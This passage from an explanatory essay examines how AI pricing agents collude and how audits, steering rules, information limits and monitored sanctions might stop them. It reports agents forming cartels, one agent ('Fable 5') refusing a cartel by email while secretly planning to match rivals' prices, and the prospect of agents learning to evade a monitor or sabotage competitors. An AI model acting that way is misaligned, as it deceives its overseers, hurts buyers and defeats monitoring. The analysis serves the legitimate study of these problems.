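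Rules that take past behaviour into account can be much stronger. Suppose that in the vending business the platform sends every customer to Sol once it cuts its price to $2.14, and keeps doing so until Sol raises its price or a competitor beats it by at least 10 cents. As long as the others only match its price, Sol earns $19.20 a day, compared with $6.50 in the cartel, so leaving the cartel is more profitable however much Sol values future profits. If the others compete to win the customers, they must undercut by at least 10 cents each time, which stops being profitable once the price reaches about $1.60, just above the cost of $1.50.

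Johnson and colleagues found that steering could help both buyers and the platform. But the simulated sellers sometimes kept prices high under neutral rules, and these gains could require rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. In the vending example, two sellers may charge the same price while only one gets any customers. Real sellers would complain, and a newcomer might struggle to make its first sale.

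Agents in the Arena formed cartels even though customers almost always bought from the cheapest machine, so a neutral rule of this kind does not always prevent collusion. Many of the cartels soon broke down.

### Auditing a seller's prices

An auditor who can't prove that sellers agreed can still test whether each seller's prices are consistent with competition. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) proposed such a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. For each price a seller charged, the auditor takes all the rounds at that price and checks whether a different price would have earned more against the rivals' actual prices. A seller passes if it could have gained very little by switching. This is essentially the "no swap regret" standard that protects a learning program from manipulation.

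A trained pair of Calvano's programs would fail the audit. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.322, but a seller that charged 1.62 while its rival stayed at 1.78 would earn 0.354. The audit excludes the price war that would follow, because the threat of retaliation keeps the collusive price up.

The test can also identify a manipulator. In the earlier example with identical products, seller A charged 100 or 40 at random and B responded with 99. B would pass, because 99 is its best price against A. A would fail, since it earns 20 a round on average and could earn 98 by slightly undercutting B. The auditor doesn't need to read emails or decide whether A's strategy counts as collusion.

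Hartline and colleagues prove that sellers stuck at collusive prices can't pass the audit if there is enough data, and that a good pricing algorithm can collect the data it needs to pass. The original audit required sellers to try every available price from time to time, so that the auditor could tell how customers would have responded. A 2025 follow-up by Hartline, Wang and Zhang relaxed this requirement by assuming the worst about anything the data don't determine.

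The audit's main weakness is that the auditor must know the seller's costs. If both sellers charge the cartel price of 1.92, a seller whose true unit cost is 1 could pass by claiming a cost of about 1.53, because 1.92 would then be its best price. Hartline and his co-authors suggest limiting claimed costs to what is reasonable for the industry. An incompetent seller, such as Opus 4.8 with its unsold premium Coke, would also fail the audit. That is acceptable if the aim is better prices for buyers, but treating a failed audit as proof of collusion would be unfair.

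### Hiding information from rivals

Cartel members can punish cheating only if they notice it, so limiting their information can reduce collusion. The programs in Calvano's study set nearly competitive prices when they had no memory of past prices, and the agents in Keppo's study charged less when some had more price data than others. RealPage's settlement likewise limits the use of confidential records.

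Delay alone does little against patient firms. Suppose firm B in the quantity duopoly notices cheating only after *k* rounds. A then gains 126.6 in each of those rounds and loses 112.5 in every later one. Cheating doesn't pay if

δᵏ ≥ 9/17.

For a program with a discount factor of 0.95, the cartel collapses once the delay exceeds 12 rounds, but the delay would have to reach 13 years for an owner who discounts the future at 5% a year. A delay may therefore disrupt programs that learn by trial and error, but not owners who understand what a cartel is worth to them.

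Hiding posted prices from competitors is also impractical in most shops, because buyers need to see them and competitors can pose as buyers. Confidential data are easier to protect, which is partly why the RealPage terms are more workable than a general ban on reading rivals' prices would be.

### Instructions and sanctions

The easiest safeguard is to tell an agent explicitly not to collude. The CMA suggests that firms do this and test how the agent behaves when its prompt changes.

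Jain and Kiran (2025) conclude in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* that efficiency language in agents' instructions can accelerate collusion. They had two Gemini agents, each acting for a firm, choose quantities of two products for ten rounds. When the instructions used neutral language about efficient production, each firm had taken one product for itself after two rounds. The agents had only partly specialised after five rounds when they were told to dominate the market and outperform the other firm.

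The test is too small to establish this. The results show how the firms divided the products but not whether they also restricted output, so buyers may not have been hurt. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than tone, because the competitive set gave the agents the goal of beating their rival. That goal, rather than the aggressive language, could have slowed the division.

*Institutional AI* tested a direct prohibition in Lin and colleagues' market-division game. It compared agents with no rules, agents with a written anti-collusion constitution in their instructions, and agents subject to monitoring and penalties. The third group had a public list of permitted conduct, sanctions and ways to return to good standing. Software looked for evidence of coordination, applied the penalties automatically and kept a log.

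Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of the 90 runs with sanctions. The written constitution produced no reliable improvement. Training may still teach language models restraint, and it probably explains why Opus 5.5 rejected collusion about thirty times in the Arena. But an owner can't rely on a sentence added to a prompt to have the same effect, and an agent may obey only in its messages. Fable 5 refused a cartel by email while planning to match its competitors' prices.

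Unlike a real authority, a simulated monitor sees every move, acts at once and has no trouble collecting fines. Agents that face the same monitor for longer might learn which signs of coordination it detects and avoid showing them while still colluding. Where firms have good reasons to specialise, penalising suspicious patterns may raise costs.

Penalties must also be large enough to deter collusion. In the duopoly, the cartel raises each firm's profit by 112.5 on sales of 1,687.5, or 6.7% of turnover. For a firm that sells nothing else, the UK's maximum fine of 10% of annual turnover equals 18 months of extra profit. Such a firm would gain from any cartel that lasted longer, even if it expected to pay the full fine, though private lawsuits and penalties for its managers would add to the deterrent. California's alternative fine of twice the gain grows with the cartel's profits, but on its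 own it deters only firms that think their chance of being caught is above half.

### Remedies that work against each other

A company worried about cartels might reward its agent for beating rivals. At λ = 1, two sellers have nothing to gain from a cartel, but each would pay about three times as much to raise the other's costs. An instruction to outperform a competitor, like the one Jain and Kiran used, could have the same effect on an agent with the tools for sabotage.

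Steering rules can create this incentive even if every agent seeks only its own profit. Under the 10-cent rule in the vending business, the seller with the protected spot gets all the customers, so competitors have good reason to attack that seller. A false complaint that gets the seller suspended for a day could keep it out of the spot for much longer. Automatic sanctions add to the danger because a saboteur could hurt a rival just by making it look guilty. A platform that adopts either remedy should check complaints before acting on them and give the spot back to a seller that was wrongly suspended.

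Hiding rivals' prices from pricing programs would make it harder for them to punish undercutting, but it could also keep prices high by accident, much as noise did in Dou's trading market. Programs that test the same prices at the same time can fail to learn that undercutting is profitable, and a program that sees its rival's price can correct this mistake.

Firms also learn from each other's data for good reasons. Dorner's fines for dishonest updates are meant to keep such sharing useful, while the RealPage terms restrict it. Pooling old records of customer behavior is much safer than pooling current prices and stock levels, but even old data can help firms coordinate if there are few competitors and their plans rarely change.

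An audit avoids part of this conflict because a seller can show its data to the auditor without showing it to rivals. A seller could still invent costs to pass the audit, much as a dishonest firm can poison a shared model with false data, so the auditor would need invoices or other records that are hard to fake.
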